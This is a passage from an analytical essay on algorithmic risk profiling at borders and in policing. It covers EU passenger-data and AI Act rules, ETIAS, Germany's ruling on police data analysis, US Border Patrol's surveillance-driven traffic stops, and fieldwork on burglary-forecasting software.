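A system with equal error rates could still treat groups very unequally if it checks some more often than others. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people at each check, whatever their race. Someone checked once a year has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged that year, while someone checked ten times has a chance of nearly 10 per cent. If an agency puts its scanners mainly in Black neighbourhoods or on flights from Pakistan, the people checked most often are more likely to be Black or Pakistani. Reformers can deal with this by counting wrong flags per person per year instead of per check.

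They have more difficulty with the choice of which offences to forecast. A force could forecast drug possession with equal accuracy for every group and never forecast wage theft or tax fraud. An audit of the drug forecasts would pass them, because it would not examine the choice of offence. Deciding which offences deserve this attention is an ordinary political matter, and structural critics are right that discussion of error rates can draw attention away from it.

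In *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders* (2026), Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who studies migration, describes harm that involves no error. She cites research by geographers who found that deaths in the Arizona desert rose sharply after the United States introduced surveillance towers, because people moved to more remote and dangerous routes. Improving the sensors would not help, since a tower that detected everyone equally well would have the same effect. Anyone who thinks these deaths are wrong must object to the policy of keeping people out in this way, or to how the government carries it out.

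Structural criticism does not show that every algorithmic system in border control and policing is wrong. Molnar calls racial sorting the organising principle of the digital border. That claim concerns border policy, which has long restricted movement from poorer and formerly colonised countries, and it is much less convincing about a map of burglaries that victims reported. Even Molnar, who expects reform to fail unless it addresses the logic of borders, wants to end the trade secrecy that lets companies hide their error rates. Structural critics also need measurements, if only to show who is being harmed.

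Live facial recognition in Britain is a partial test of Amoore's claim that correcting an algorithm amplifies its effects. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory found that the police software performed about equally across ethnic groups if forces set a high enough match threshold, but wrongly matched Black people more often at lower ones. South Wales Police, which had stopped using the software after losing a court case brought by Ed Bridges, then resumed, and in August 2025 the Home Office announced ten more vans for other forces. The audit probably spared some Black passers-by a wrongful stop at each deployment, but it also removed one of the main objections to more deployments.

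## Legal limits on profiling before an offence

Even if an audit shows that a system makes equally many mistakes about two groups, it does not settle whether officials may act against someone for fitting a pattern. Amoore doubts that law can do much to limit such action. In *The deep border* she argues that a state that sorts people into clusters can pursue racist border controls while getting round rights that rely on fixed categories such as race. European law is a good test of her view because its judges and legislators have written detailed rules on passenger profiling, crime prediction and police data analysis.

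### What the EU's Court allowed

The EU adopted its PNR directive in 2016. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the law that applied it in Belgium, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), but read it much more narrowly than its wording suggests.

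According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a government may collect booking data on all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must select particular routes or airports and justify the choice. The judges also ruled that governments cannot keep every passenger's data for the full five years. Amoore thinks limits like these don't address the danger, which she locates in what analysts infer from the data, but much of the judgment concerns what they may infer.

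Each country has a unit that receives the bookings and compares them with databases or with "pre-determined criteria". The directive allowed comparison with any "relevant" database. The judges feared that this would permit data mining across intelligence agencies' files, producing detailed profiles of people who had only planned a flight. They therefore limited the databases to those of people or objects that the authorities are already seeking. A unit may check whether a passenger is wanted for arrest, but may not compare the booking with tax records or social media posts.

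The criteria have to target people whom officials might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. Analysts may not base them on race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, trade union membership, health or sexuality, or use a neutrally worded criterion that puts people with one of those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. They may use the way people prepare for and make their journeys. The Manchester alert about a ticket from a youth hostel would probably be lawful under these rules, and the Semaphore rule about British citizens of Pakistani origin would not.

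Analysts must consider circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as those that count against them. The e-Borders team did this when it stopped treating late one-way tickets as suspicious on ski routes. The judges thus legally required the kind of correction that Amoore's interviewees described as good practice.

### A norm that people must move

The judges took the word "pre-determined" to exclude machine learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, "without human intervention or review". They reasoned that staff might be unable to work out why such a system had picked a passenger, which would make their review pointless, and that the passenger might then be unable to show a court that the result was discriminatory.

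The same judgment still allows Amoore's mobile norm to change as often as analysts like, provided that a person changes it. It requires analysts to review their criteria regularly, keep up with changing circumstances and use experience to reduce false positives. It does prohibit the kind of change that affected the invented traveller at (2.8, 2.8), whose rating changed because software recalculated a group's centre.

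Other designs are harder to place.

| Design | Does it change its criteria without a person's approval? | Can staff explain a match? | Position under the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts write the rules and revise them | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Software finds rules in past bookings and analysts approve some | No | Usually, though perhaps not why the pattern exists | Probably allowed |
| Engineers retrain a neural network once a year and managers approve it | No | Often not | Disputed |
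| Clusters update themselves as data arrive | Yes | Often not | Prohibited |

A 2023 post on the legal site Verfassungsblog calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable. Another legal commentary, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, interprets the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. That interpretation would make the legality of the second design doubtful too.

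The third design matters most to Amoore's argument because it is the most likely form of a deep border. The judges' wording seems to permit it, since the network stays fixed until a person replaces it, but their reasons count against it because a fixed network can be just as opaque as one that keeps changing. If later courts follow those reasons, they will restrict learned features largely because nobody has put the suspicion into words, which is also what worries Amoore.

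### What the reviewer must do

Since most automated matches are wrong, the Court required a member of staff to check each one individually. Governments must give these reviewers clear and objective criteria, and the unit must keep records of what it did. Reviewers may pass on a case only if it supports a reasonable suspicion, and must drop it if they believe the result is discriminatory. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

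Amoore calls the human in the loop an impossible figure, but this reviewer doesn't have to understand every weight in a model, only to judge whether there are grounds to suspect a passenger. The criteria are supposed to be simple enough for that. The difficulty is finding enough evidence. In the invented ski example, the corrected rule flagged 150 people, of whom eight were of real interest. The Court set no figure for reasonable suspicion, but suppose it requires at least a one-in-four chance. The reviewer would have to dismiss 118 of the 142 innocent passengers without losing any of the eight (8 ÷ 32 = 25 per cent), which would be hard to do from a booking.

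Properly applied, the standard would therefore rule out many pattern matches, and a unit that passes most matches on is probably not applying it. Drivers in the United States make a related argument, that traffic stops prompted by their travel patterns violate the Constitution.

Another ruling by the Court of Justice bears on Amoore's view that an officer who obeys a red flag has decided nothing. In December 2023 the court considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores customers for lenders, and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The legal solution is therefore to make somebody answer for the score. The case arose under general data protection law, which does not apply to the police, but the EU's separate rules for police data restrict automated decisions in similar terms.

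The campaign group EDRi regretted that the Court had found the directive compatible with fundamental rights, which lets agencies keep checking everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The academic article *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* examines how these systems create the "risky" travellers they then govern. The judgment regulates that process but does not end it, and it does not bind Britain, which had already left the EU.

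### Predicting crime from a profile

The EU's 2024 AI Act goes further than the judgment in one respect, by banning one kind of prediction outright. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Recital 42, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, connects the ban with the presumption of innocence. It says that people should be "judged on their actual behaviour", and lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as characteristics that are not enough on their own.

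The EU AI Act's ban on predicting offences exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to the crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only when three conditions are all met. Someone must be supplying or using the system, it must predict the risk that a person will offend, and it must do so solely from profiling or personal traits. The think tank considers this a high threshold.

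Chicago's list shows how much depends on the word "solely" in the EU ban. A model that ranked residents by their arrests and associates, with nobody checking the result, would probably be illegal. Arrests are facts, but an arrest two years ago is not directly linked to a shooting that has not happened. If detectives reviewed each name and added current evidence of a feud, the same list could fall outside the ban. Lawmakers evidently wanted to preserve ordinary detective work, but a department could add a hasty human check just to keep using its software.

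Several practices described by Amoore and other critics fall outside the ban altogether:

- **Forecasts about places.** The prohibition concerns predictions about people, and the Commission's guidelines generally exclude forecasts of where crime will occur. *Recital 42* also exempts tools that customs officers use to predict where drugs are, for example from known trafficking routes. Patrol software such as PredPol could therefore continue, although the best evidence of feedback loops concerns software of that type.
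- **Immigration risk.** The ban covers predictions of criminal offences. A system that predicts whether a visitor will overstay is not covered where overstaying is only an administrative matter.
- **Ordinary business checks.** According to Freshfields, a law firm, the ban covers banks that must screen customers for money laundering, but generally not companies that profile people to protect their own interests, like the casinos in Amoore's account of fraud software.
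- **Rules that people write.** The Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people alone have defined. Semaphore's rules would probably not qualify.

The last exclusion has an odd result when combined with the PNR judgment. The Court pushed passenger units towards rules written by analysts, which are the rules most likely to fall outside the AI Act. Of the two, only the judgment would then limit a rule that flags late one-way tickets on a watched route, and it applies only to passenger data. Neither would cover an agency that wrote similar rules about welfare claimants, though general equality and data protection law would still apply.

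### High-risk systems and the postponement

Systems outside the ban may still count as high-risk. The Act's list includes police tools that assess a person's risk of offending using more than profiling alone, tools that profile suspects during investigations, and tools that assess whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk. It also includes tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. Like the ban, the list does not include patrol forecasts about places.

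The European Commission's guidance on the list includes an example of a high-risk system, a police tool that combines restraining orders, social services records and other data to estimate the danger to a possible victim of domestic violence. Because the tool profiles people, it cannot use the Act's exemption for systems that have little influence on decisions. This category would have been useful in the case of the British homicide project, in which officials considered using records of victimhood to predict violence.

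Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, document how the system works, make it record its operation and design it so that a person can overrule it. They must also help users avoid relying on it too much, which is close to Amoore's worry about the surgeon and the robot. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system, and people affected by an important decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. Agencies must register these systems, but the public cannot see the part of the register that covers policing and border control.

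These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted gives agencies until the end of 2030 to bring AI components of the EU's large border and police databases into compliance if those components were put into service before August 2027, although the ban in Article 5 already applies to them. For now, the EU's rules on AI prohibit the most extreme kind of individual crime prediction and leave most of the rest to older law.

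### The EU's travel authorisation

One of those databases will belong to the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), a permit for people who do not need a visa. The Government of the Netherlands expects it to apply to citizens of 59 countries who visit any of 30 European countries. Applicants will fill in an online form and pay €20.

Under the 2018 regulation that created the scheme, software will compare each application with a watchlist and EU, Europol and Interpol databases. It will also apply screening rules, which the regulation defines as "an algorithm enabling profiling". These rules combine indicators from a short list: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, and type of job. A unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the combinations, which may not be based on race, religion or political opinion, or solely on sex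 or age.

The system will automatically approve an application that has no match. If there is one, Frontex staff first check that it concerns the right person, and then officials in one member state assess the case. These officials may never refuse an application automatically because it matched a risk indicator. Refused applicants receive reasons and can appeal.

The criteria in the PNR judgment, such as a late ticket or an odd route, concern what a passenger has done, whereas every indicator on the ETIAS list describes who the applicant is or where they live. Recital 42 treats nationality and place of residence as unfit to be the sole basis for predicting crime, but the EU's own travel scheme may use the two together to select people for extra checks. A defender would answer that a check is much milder than an accusation and that an official makes the decision. But the visa tool's red ratings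 also led only to extra checks, and critics argued that the colour influenced the caseworkers.

The scheme could also repeat that tool's mistake of counting refusals as signs of risk. The regulation allows risks to be defined from unusual rates of overstaying in a group of travellers, but also from unusual rates of refusal at the border or of an ETIAS permit. Frontex must evaluate the indicators after introducing them, and could then leave refusals out.

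Nobody can yet measure any of this, because ETIAS has not started. It was due in the last quarter of 2026, but in August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. The Commission told the consumer organisation Which? that it would set a date once all the conditions were in place (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). The permit depends on the Entry/Exit System, a database of visitors' fingerprints and faces whose checks have caused long queues at some airports. In October, Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) also traced the delay to that system, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) described a launch in 2026 as unlikely.

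### The German ruling on police data

Germany's Constitutional Court dealt more directly with inference in a judgment of 16 February 2023. It concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police use software to link data they already held. Police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year on hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir software, while Hamburg's police had not yet begun.

The judges held that such analysis interferes with people's right to control information about themselves, even if the police obtained every item lawfully, because linking the items can reveal something new about a person. This is very close to Amoore's argument that the flag comes from the relation between items of data. The judges added that the interference grows with the amount of data, particularly data on witnesses and others whom nobody suspects, and with the power of the method. They considered the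 interference especially serious when the software learns or rates how dangerous people are.

Legislators can therefore let the police use wide-ranging data and powerful methods, but only when facts point to a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. Alternatively, they can accept weaker grounds if the law itself limits the data and methods enough to make the analysis less intrusive. Hesse and Hamburg had done neither, so the Court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

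The first option lets the police use the strongest tools for precaution but not for pre-emption. The same Court had made a similar distinction in 2006, in a case about the search for terrorist "sleepers" after 11 September 2001. Police had screened the records of millions of people for young men with particular religious and national backgrounds, and had found no sleepers. The judges ruled that such a search required a specific danger, not just a general fear of attacks.

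The 2023 ruling changed the conditions for using the software but did not end its use. Hesse passed a new provision in the summer of 2023 and kept hessenDATA. Bavaria gave its police comparable powers in 2024, and in July 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation that had supported the earlier case, filed a constitutional complaint against those powers. Amoore could cite this as support for her claim that such systems persist after they are defeated. But a successor that is allowed to search less data, and only on stronger grounds, has different consequences for the people whose data it holds.

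### Innocence, reasons and inferred attributes

The presumption of innocence offers limited protection against risk flags. In European human rights law, it protects people charged with a criminal offence, chiefly by requiring the prosecution to prove its case. An officer who opens a suitcase has not charged its owner, and the Chicago police had not charged Robert McDaniel when they warned him. Recital 42 of the EU AI Act uses the idea more broadly, as a principle for how officials should judge people, but the binding article on this subject covers only some predictions of crime.

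The requirement of reasonable suspicion is more useful to the flagged traveller because it applies before any charge. It also works without a protected category. Discrimination law offered the injured skiers nothing because they were not a race or a religion, but a reviewer who had to find grounds for suspecting one of them would probably have found none. Amoore's doubt is therefore too broad, because the law can limit the use of any inferred attribute by requiring that it justify the particular interference with the particular person.

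Her doubt is stronger on discrimination. The judgment prohibits criteria that indirectly disadvantage an ethnic group, but enforcing this depends on someone detecting the disadvantage. The PNR directive forbids units to process data that reveal a passenger's ethnic origin and requires them to delete any they receive. This protects passengers from crude profiling, but it leaves the unit without the figures needed to show that a rule about routes and payment mainly affects one group. An independent body could collect those figures by surveying a sample of the passengers whom officers stop. Without such figures, enforcement of the rule against indirect discrimination depends largely on reviewers' impressions.

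The right to reasons has a similar gap between principle and practice. While the authorities are dealing with a case, passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and software work, though not necessarily which criteria applied to them. If they go to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passengers unless state security is at risk. This is much better than the situation Amoore describes, in which the standard is unpublished and cannot be challenged. But it helps only people who know that a flag affected them. If an officer searches a passenger's bag and returns it, the passenger may never find out that software selected it. The security exception is also likely to cover many terrorism cases, where errors are hardest to detect.

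A traveller may not be able to use even a full explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that such customers are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and suggested that the account could say how different data would have changed the result. For a passenger flagged by a written rule, that might be "you would not have been selected if you had booked a week earlier". For the traveller at (2.8, 2.8), the explanation is that twenty strangers' records were added to the data. The traveller can understand this but has no evidence to offer against it, because it isn't about anything they did.

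The best legal answer to that traveller is to forbid the method, as the Court did for passenger data. No such ban protects an asylum seeker whose kind of persecution no tribunal has recognised. The AI Act will require officials to oversee a tool that helps with asylum cases and to explain its part in a refusal, but neither duty gives them a reason to accept a new kind of claim.

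## A case where border control and predictive policing meet: US Border Patrol's traffic stops

European judges could limit passenger profiling because governments had written the practice into law. In the United States, Border Patrol agents built a similar system for drivers and kept it mostly secret for about a decade. Tau and Burke (2025) gave the first detailed account of it on 20 November 2025 in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press article based on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents. They found that Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers, flags those whose journeys look suspicious and asks local police to stop some of them.

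Border Patrol is the branch of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) that polices the land between official crossings. It works mainly within 100 miles of the border, though CBP says its agents may operate anywhere in the country. One of its cameras near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico, and another, near the Michigan-Indiana line, photographed traffic heading towards Chicago. Many of the drivers it watches have not crossed a border. Ordinary police officers make the stops, based on the border agency's forecasts.

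### From a camera to a search

Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads each plate number and records the location. Border Patrol hides some of its cameras in the orange barrels that mark roadworks. It can also use a national network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration. It has had access to private companies' license plate readers too, including at least 1,600 in 22 states through Flock Safety. Flock says it has paused its pilots with CBP. Operation Stonegarden, a federal grant scheme, pays for local police to buy readers and work overtime, and Border Patrol connects those readers to its own system. In 2025 Congress gave the scheme $450 million for four years, about a third more than in the previous four years.

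When CBP got authority to run the programme in 2017, it said it would remove hidden cameras after each investigation. In October 2025 an Associated Press photographer visited more than two dozen sites named in Arizona permit applications and found most of the hidden equipment still there. A measure presented as temporary had become permanent, as the British Semaphore pilot had.

The simplest use of the cameras is to look for plates on a list of wanted vehicles. A more ambitious use, which needs no list, is to work out what agents call "patterns of life" from the plate data and have an algorithm flag unusual ones for a person to inspect. Agents have treated short trips to the border region, backcountry roads and rental cars as suspicious, and they look for drivers who seem to be avoiding checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not establish exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick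 turnaround.

If Border Patrol flagged every vehicle that entered the border region for the first time in 90 days and left within 24 hours, it would catch some couriers collecting drugs, but also people who had driven down for a funeral or a job interview. The cameras would record these journeys accurately, but they could not record why people made them.

An agent who thinks a flag is worth pursuing tells the local police, sometimes in a WhatsApp group. In one group, called Northwest Highway, agents and Texas deputies traded tips about people who had done little more than drive to the border region and back. An officer then finds a traffic offence to justify a stop, such as speeding, tinted windows or an air freshener that blocks the driver's view. One deputy testified that under the Texas code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". During the stop, the officer asks about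 the journey and tries to search the car.

### Two drivers in Texas

A lawsuit by a driver, Alek Schott, brought much of this to light. In March 2022 he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs for work, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, and went to a business meeting with a female colleague the next morning. Federal agents knew about the hotel and the colleague, and asked the Bexar County sheriff's office to stop him on his way home. A deputy pulled him over near San Antonio for drifting across the painted line at the edge of the road. Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a non-profit firm, wrote in the *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) that video showed he had stayed in his lane.

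Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The deputy had Schott sit in the patrol car, questioned him about his work and travel, and then told him that his unit looked for smugglers and did not write traffic tickets. Schott refused a search, so the deputy called for a drug dog. In the body camera footage, the dog's handler gestures upwards and the dog puts its paws on the truck, which the handler recorded as an alert. Deputies searched the truck for 40 minutes and found nothing, and the one who had stopped Schott said that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens".

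When Schott complained, internal affairs officers told him to file a lawsuit if he didn't like how they worked. According to The Civil Rights Lawyer, a website run by a West Virginia attorney, the office reopened the case and fired the deputy after the attorney's video about the stop went viral.

Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small company that carries parcels to families in Mexico, had a worse experience in February 2025. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had asked for the stop because it thought the truck might contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which found none, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors never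 charged him and eventually gave up trying to seize the cash, the truck and the trailer. By then the employer had spent about $20,000 on lawyers.

### Hiding the tip

Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, the last because the traffic offence walls off the federal tip. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that he wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, a phrase that acknowledges a tip without revealing who sent it or why. Former officials told Tau and Burke that Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid disclosing how it used its hidden cameras.

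Hiding a tip in this way can be a form of parallel construction, in which investigators create a second trail of evidence to conceal a secret source. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration was passing on intelligence, some from the National Security Agency, and instructing agents to "recreate" the trail by ordinary police methods. The practice protects sources, and it can also protect the patterns an algorithm looks for, which smugglers could avoid if they knew them. But a judge who sees only a speeding offence has no reason to ask how often the algorithm is wrong, and the defendant does not know to raise the question.

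### Financial records

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed the name of Border Patrol's units for this work, Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. They analyse financial activity as well as movements. Reporters identified teams in the Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and the Laredo sector, on the Mexican border, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. CBP has 20 sectors and would not say whether others have teams.

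The reporters traced one stop, that of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May 2026. A Border Patrol analyst had noticed "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", looked up Olson's previous arrests and criminal history, and alerted the state's highway patrol. A sergeant stopped Olson, giving an obstructed number plate as the reason. Officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it.

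Olson's case supports the agency better than the two Texas cases do, since police reported finding drugs after a tip about drugs. But the analyst also knew about Olson's criminal history, which may have been the main reason for suspicion, so the case is weaker evidence for financial profiling. Outsiders cannot judge this, because CBP declined to say which transactions it monitors or whether it gets warrants. The privacy organisation EPIC objects in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency will not explain how it obtained the records.

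CBP has defended its work publicly in general terms. It told the Associated Press that its plate readers help identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, that their use is governed by a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and constitutional protections, and that it could not give operational details for national security reasons. After the reports about financial data, a spokesperson described the teams' work as "intelligence-informed analysis", according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Border Patrol is monitoring US drivers*.

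### The verdict and the Constitution

On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for violating Schott's Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches and seizures. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic offence had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom.

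Schott sued the county, its sheriff and two deputies, so the verdict does not bind Border Patrol. The verdict also did not depend on whether the agency may track drivers or infer suspicion from their routes. Schott asked for an injunction too, but that is for the judge to decide, not the jury. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) makes the result sound broader than this.

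Other drivers would find the verdict hard to use because the Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a traffic stop is lawful if the officer has good grounds to think the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive. Schott could prove from video that he had broken none, but Gutierrez Lugo, if he really was driving five miles an hour too fast, could not have won by challenging the stop itself. He might have had a better argument about what followed, since the Court ruled in 2015 that police may not prolong a stop to investigate another crime without reasonable suspicion of it.

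Other constitutional arguments concern the tracking itself. In a letter to CBP's commissioner, Senator Ed Markey (2025) told the agency to stop using the system at once, relying on *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for records of where a person's phone has been. A large enough network of cameras could reveal much the same thing, although a car is recorded only when it passes a reader, while a phone produces records almost wherever its owner goes. The argument therefore gets stronger as the government connects more networks. Tau and Burke (2025) report in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* that courts have so far generally upheld plate readers on public roads. One court upheld the 176 readers in Norfolk, Virginia, and residents announced an appeal in January 2026.

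The financial data raise a similar question. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in their bank records. In *Carpenter* the justices declined to extend that reasoning to phone locations but did not overrule *Miller*, so analysts can argue that bank records are still available without a warrant.

In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed Border Patrol agents near the border to consider a road's usual traffic, together with other specific facts, when deciding whether they had reasonable suspicion. An unusual route can therefore help justify a stop, though whether it could ever do so by itself is a further question. If Border Patrol's patterns were strong evidence, officers could describe them in court and let a judge assess them. Citing an air freshener instead keeps the method hidden from smugglers, but it also prevents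 the judge from assessing it.

American courts have mostly examined the stop and the search, so a driver whose stop was lawful may never get a ruling on the inference that led to the stop. Germany's Constitutional Court started instead with what police can learn by linking data they already hold lawfully.

### What the searches find

CBP has not published a hit rate for these stops. The public evidence consists of three remarks, two of them by former officials who spoke anonymously.

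| Source | What they said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Former agent in California | The programme found contraband 85 per cent of the time, once he had learned which patterns were suspicious | The number of stops, and how many flags he ignored |
| Former official in another sector | He knew of no successful interdictions based solely on plate patterns | Cases in which agents combined patterns with other information |
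| Deputy who stopped Schott | Nine searches in ten end as Schott's did | Whether those searches began with federal tips |

The remarks could all be accurate. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 flags and passes on only the 20 that look worst, and police find contraband in 17 of those vehicles. The agent's success rate is 85 per cent, mostly because the agent judged that the other 980 flags were not worth a stop. Because smugglers are rare, most flags passed to police will be false unless somebody sorts them this carefully. The messages on Northwest Highway don't suggest such careful sorting.

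The deputy's remark is the most damaging if it is close to the truth. Police who search a car without consent usually need probable cause to think it contains evidence of a crime. Courts have never expressed that standard as a percentage, but one chance in ten would be hard to reconcile with it. But the deputy made the remark offhand to an annoyed driver, so it is not a reliable statistic.

Arrest records cannot show how often the flags are justified, because a search that finds nothing seldom leads to a court case, and when a search does find something, the police report may not mention the flag. Markey asked CBP for data that would show this, including its accuracy tests, the number of flags that led to stops or arrests, and the number it later judged unjustified.

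### How well the theories fit

Amoore's account of association closely fits the flagging stage. A night near the border, a hotel stay and a quick return are each unremarkable, but together they raised suspicion. In that sense, Schott's flag was a data derivative. He fully explained his trip to the deputy, saying where he worked and why he had travelled, but it made no difference. He could not respond to the flag itself because he didn't know it existed.

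Amoore tends to explain this predicament by how the models work, but here much of it came from a decision not to tell Schott the reason for the stop. If the deputy had said "you drove to the border region and came straight back", Schott could have described his meeting and offered to phone his colleague, without anyone having to explain an algorithm. Disclosure would have given him much of what Amoore says a flagged person lacks.

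Amoore's account is also less convincing on the officers. In it, the person at the desk receives a definite output and merely applies it. But the Texas deputies had to find or invent an offence, decide to keep Schott waiting for a dog, and decide what counted as an alert. One former official described the programme as a more sophisticated version of what agents had always done, which was to develop hunches about smugglers' routes and then find a legal reason to stop the car. On that view, the software lets agents have hunches over a wider area. The stops are older than the software. *Rethinking Federal Inducement of Pretext Stops* (Heydari, 2024) catalogues how federal agencies have long trained and paid local police to make them.

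Police also have a financial motive for these stops, which has little to do with prediction. Civil forfeiture allows them to take property they suspect is connected to crime without convicting its owner, and Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025) describes officers doing this after whisper stops. An owner who loses $5,000 has little reason to spend $20,000 on lawyers to get it back, so police can profit from a stop even if the forecast behind it was wrong. Nobody has shown that money prompted the stop of Gutierrez Lugo, but after police searched for contraband and found none, they arrested him because of his cash.

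That sequence seems to fit Massumi's account, in which action against a suspected threat produces a new one. Critics concerned with equality would point out that the new suspicion arose from how Latino customers pay, which could bring suspicion on many other drivers who serve them. Defenders of risk targeting can fairly answthat the officer might have arrested a driver carrying that much cash after any traffic stop, with or without an algorithm. They cannot use their stronger argument here, that tested data are better than hunches, until CBP publishes some tests.

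The case also bears on foreclosure. Markey warned that the cameras could let the government follow women who travel to another state for an abortion, or track journalists and activists. Tau and Burke describe no stops of that kind, but a driver stopped for such a reason would probably be told only about a turn signal or a dirty number plate.

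## Whether agencies act as the theory says: evidence from fieldwork

Outsiders know about Border Patrol's analysts mainly from court records, documents and former officials. Researchers have had closer access to people doing similar work in European police forces, in Los Angeles and in the units that screen airline bookings. Many of these researchers doubt that theories of pre-emption describe the work well. They met staff who distrusted the software, overruled it or had no time to act on it, and much of the software did little more than count past crimes.

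These sceptics think theorists have relied too much on what vendors and officials promise. Amoore's e-Borders interviewees, for example, were describing a system they were still building. In *Criminal Futures* (2021), Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese contrast a typical promise with ordinary practice. In a 2012 IBM advertisement, a computer in a patrol car tells an officer where a robbery is about to happen, and the officer is waiting outside the shop when the robber arrives. In a Swiss police station one Monday morning in 2016, an officer loaded the weekend's burglary reports into a program that marked risky areas. The officer then discarded one alert because the burglary behind it seemed to result from relationship trouble.

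### Burglary forecasts in Germany and Switzerland

Egbert and Leese studied seven German and four Swiss police forces between 2016 and 2019. They carried out 62 interviews, collected 378 documents and shadowed analysts using forecasting software. Six of the forces used PRECOBS, a commercial program for forecasting burglaries, at some point in those years.

PRECOBS relies on the finding that professional burglars who succeed in a neighbourhood often strike again nearby within days. It uses a few details of each burglary, such as the time, the address, the type of housing, the method and what was stolen. The program marks the surrounding area as risky for up to a week if these details together suggest a professional, and issues no alert if they suggest an amateur. Egbert and Leese point out that, strictly speaking, the program extends an already recorded crime in time and space. They found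 little big data or artificial intelligence in everyday use. The main gain was speed, because older forecasts had often arrived after the burglars had moved on.

Every force required a human operator to approve an alert before it went out. Operators gave examples of alerts they had rejected or would reject, such as those prompted by a television taken after a break-up or by bicycles stolen from a basement. One operator would not send an alert if a witness had seen the burglar, because the burglar would probably not risk coming back. Senior officers encouraged operators to overrule the program.

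This is good evidence against Amoore's view that the human in the loop is "an impossible figure", because the operators had information about the burglary that the program lacked. Staff who have only a passenger's booking don't have that kind of extra information.

Another of the book's findings supports Amoore. Alerts pile up because each lasts for days. If an operator approves three a day and each lasts a week, the force has 21 risky areas at any time, and two 15-minute visits to each would take ten and a half hours of patrol time a day. One analyst had 20 alerts running at once, could not act on them all and had no criteria for choosing between them. Others changed the program's settings to get fewer. "If I get too many alerts, I adjust the criteria a bit," one operator said. Whether a street counted as risky therefore depended partly on how many officers were free, which fits what Amoore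 heard about adjustable thresholds.

### What patrols did with the alerts

Most patrol officers told Egbert and Leese that they tried to visit the marked areas, but emergency calls came first and on busy shifts there was no time. Their managers could not check whether they went, because police unions in both countries oppose tracking patrol cars and privacy law restricts it. One interviewee complained about colleagues who put the handout in a back pocket and forgot it.

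Patrol officers also had little to gain from the work. An officer who spends three hours in a quiet street has no result to show a supervisor, while colleagues who stop drivers on a main road may return with three confiscated licences. This is far from the constant intervention that theorists of pre-emption describe.

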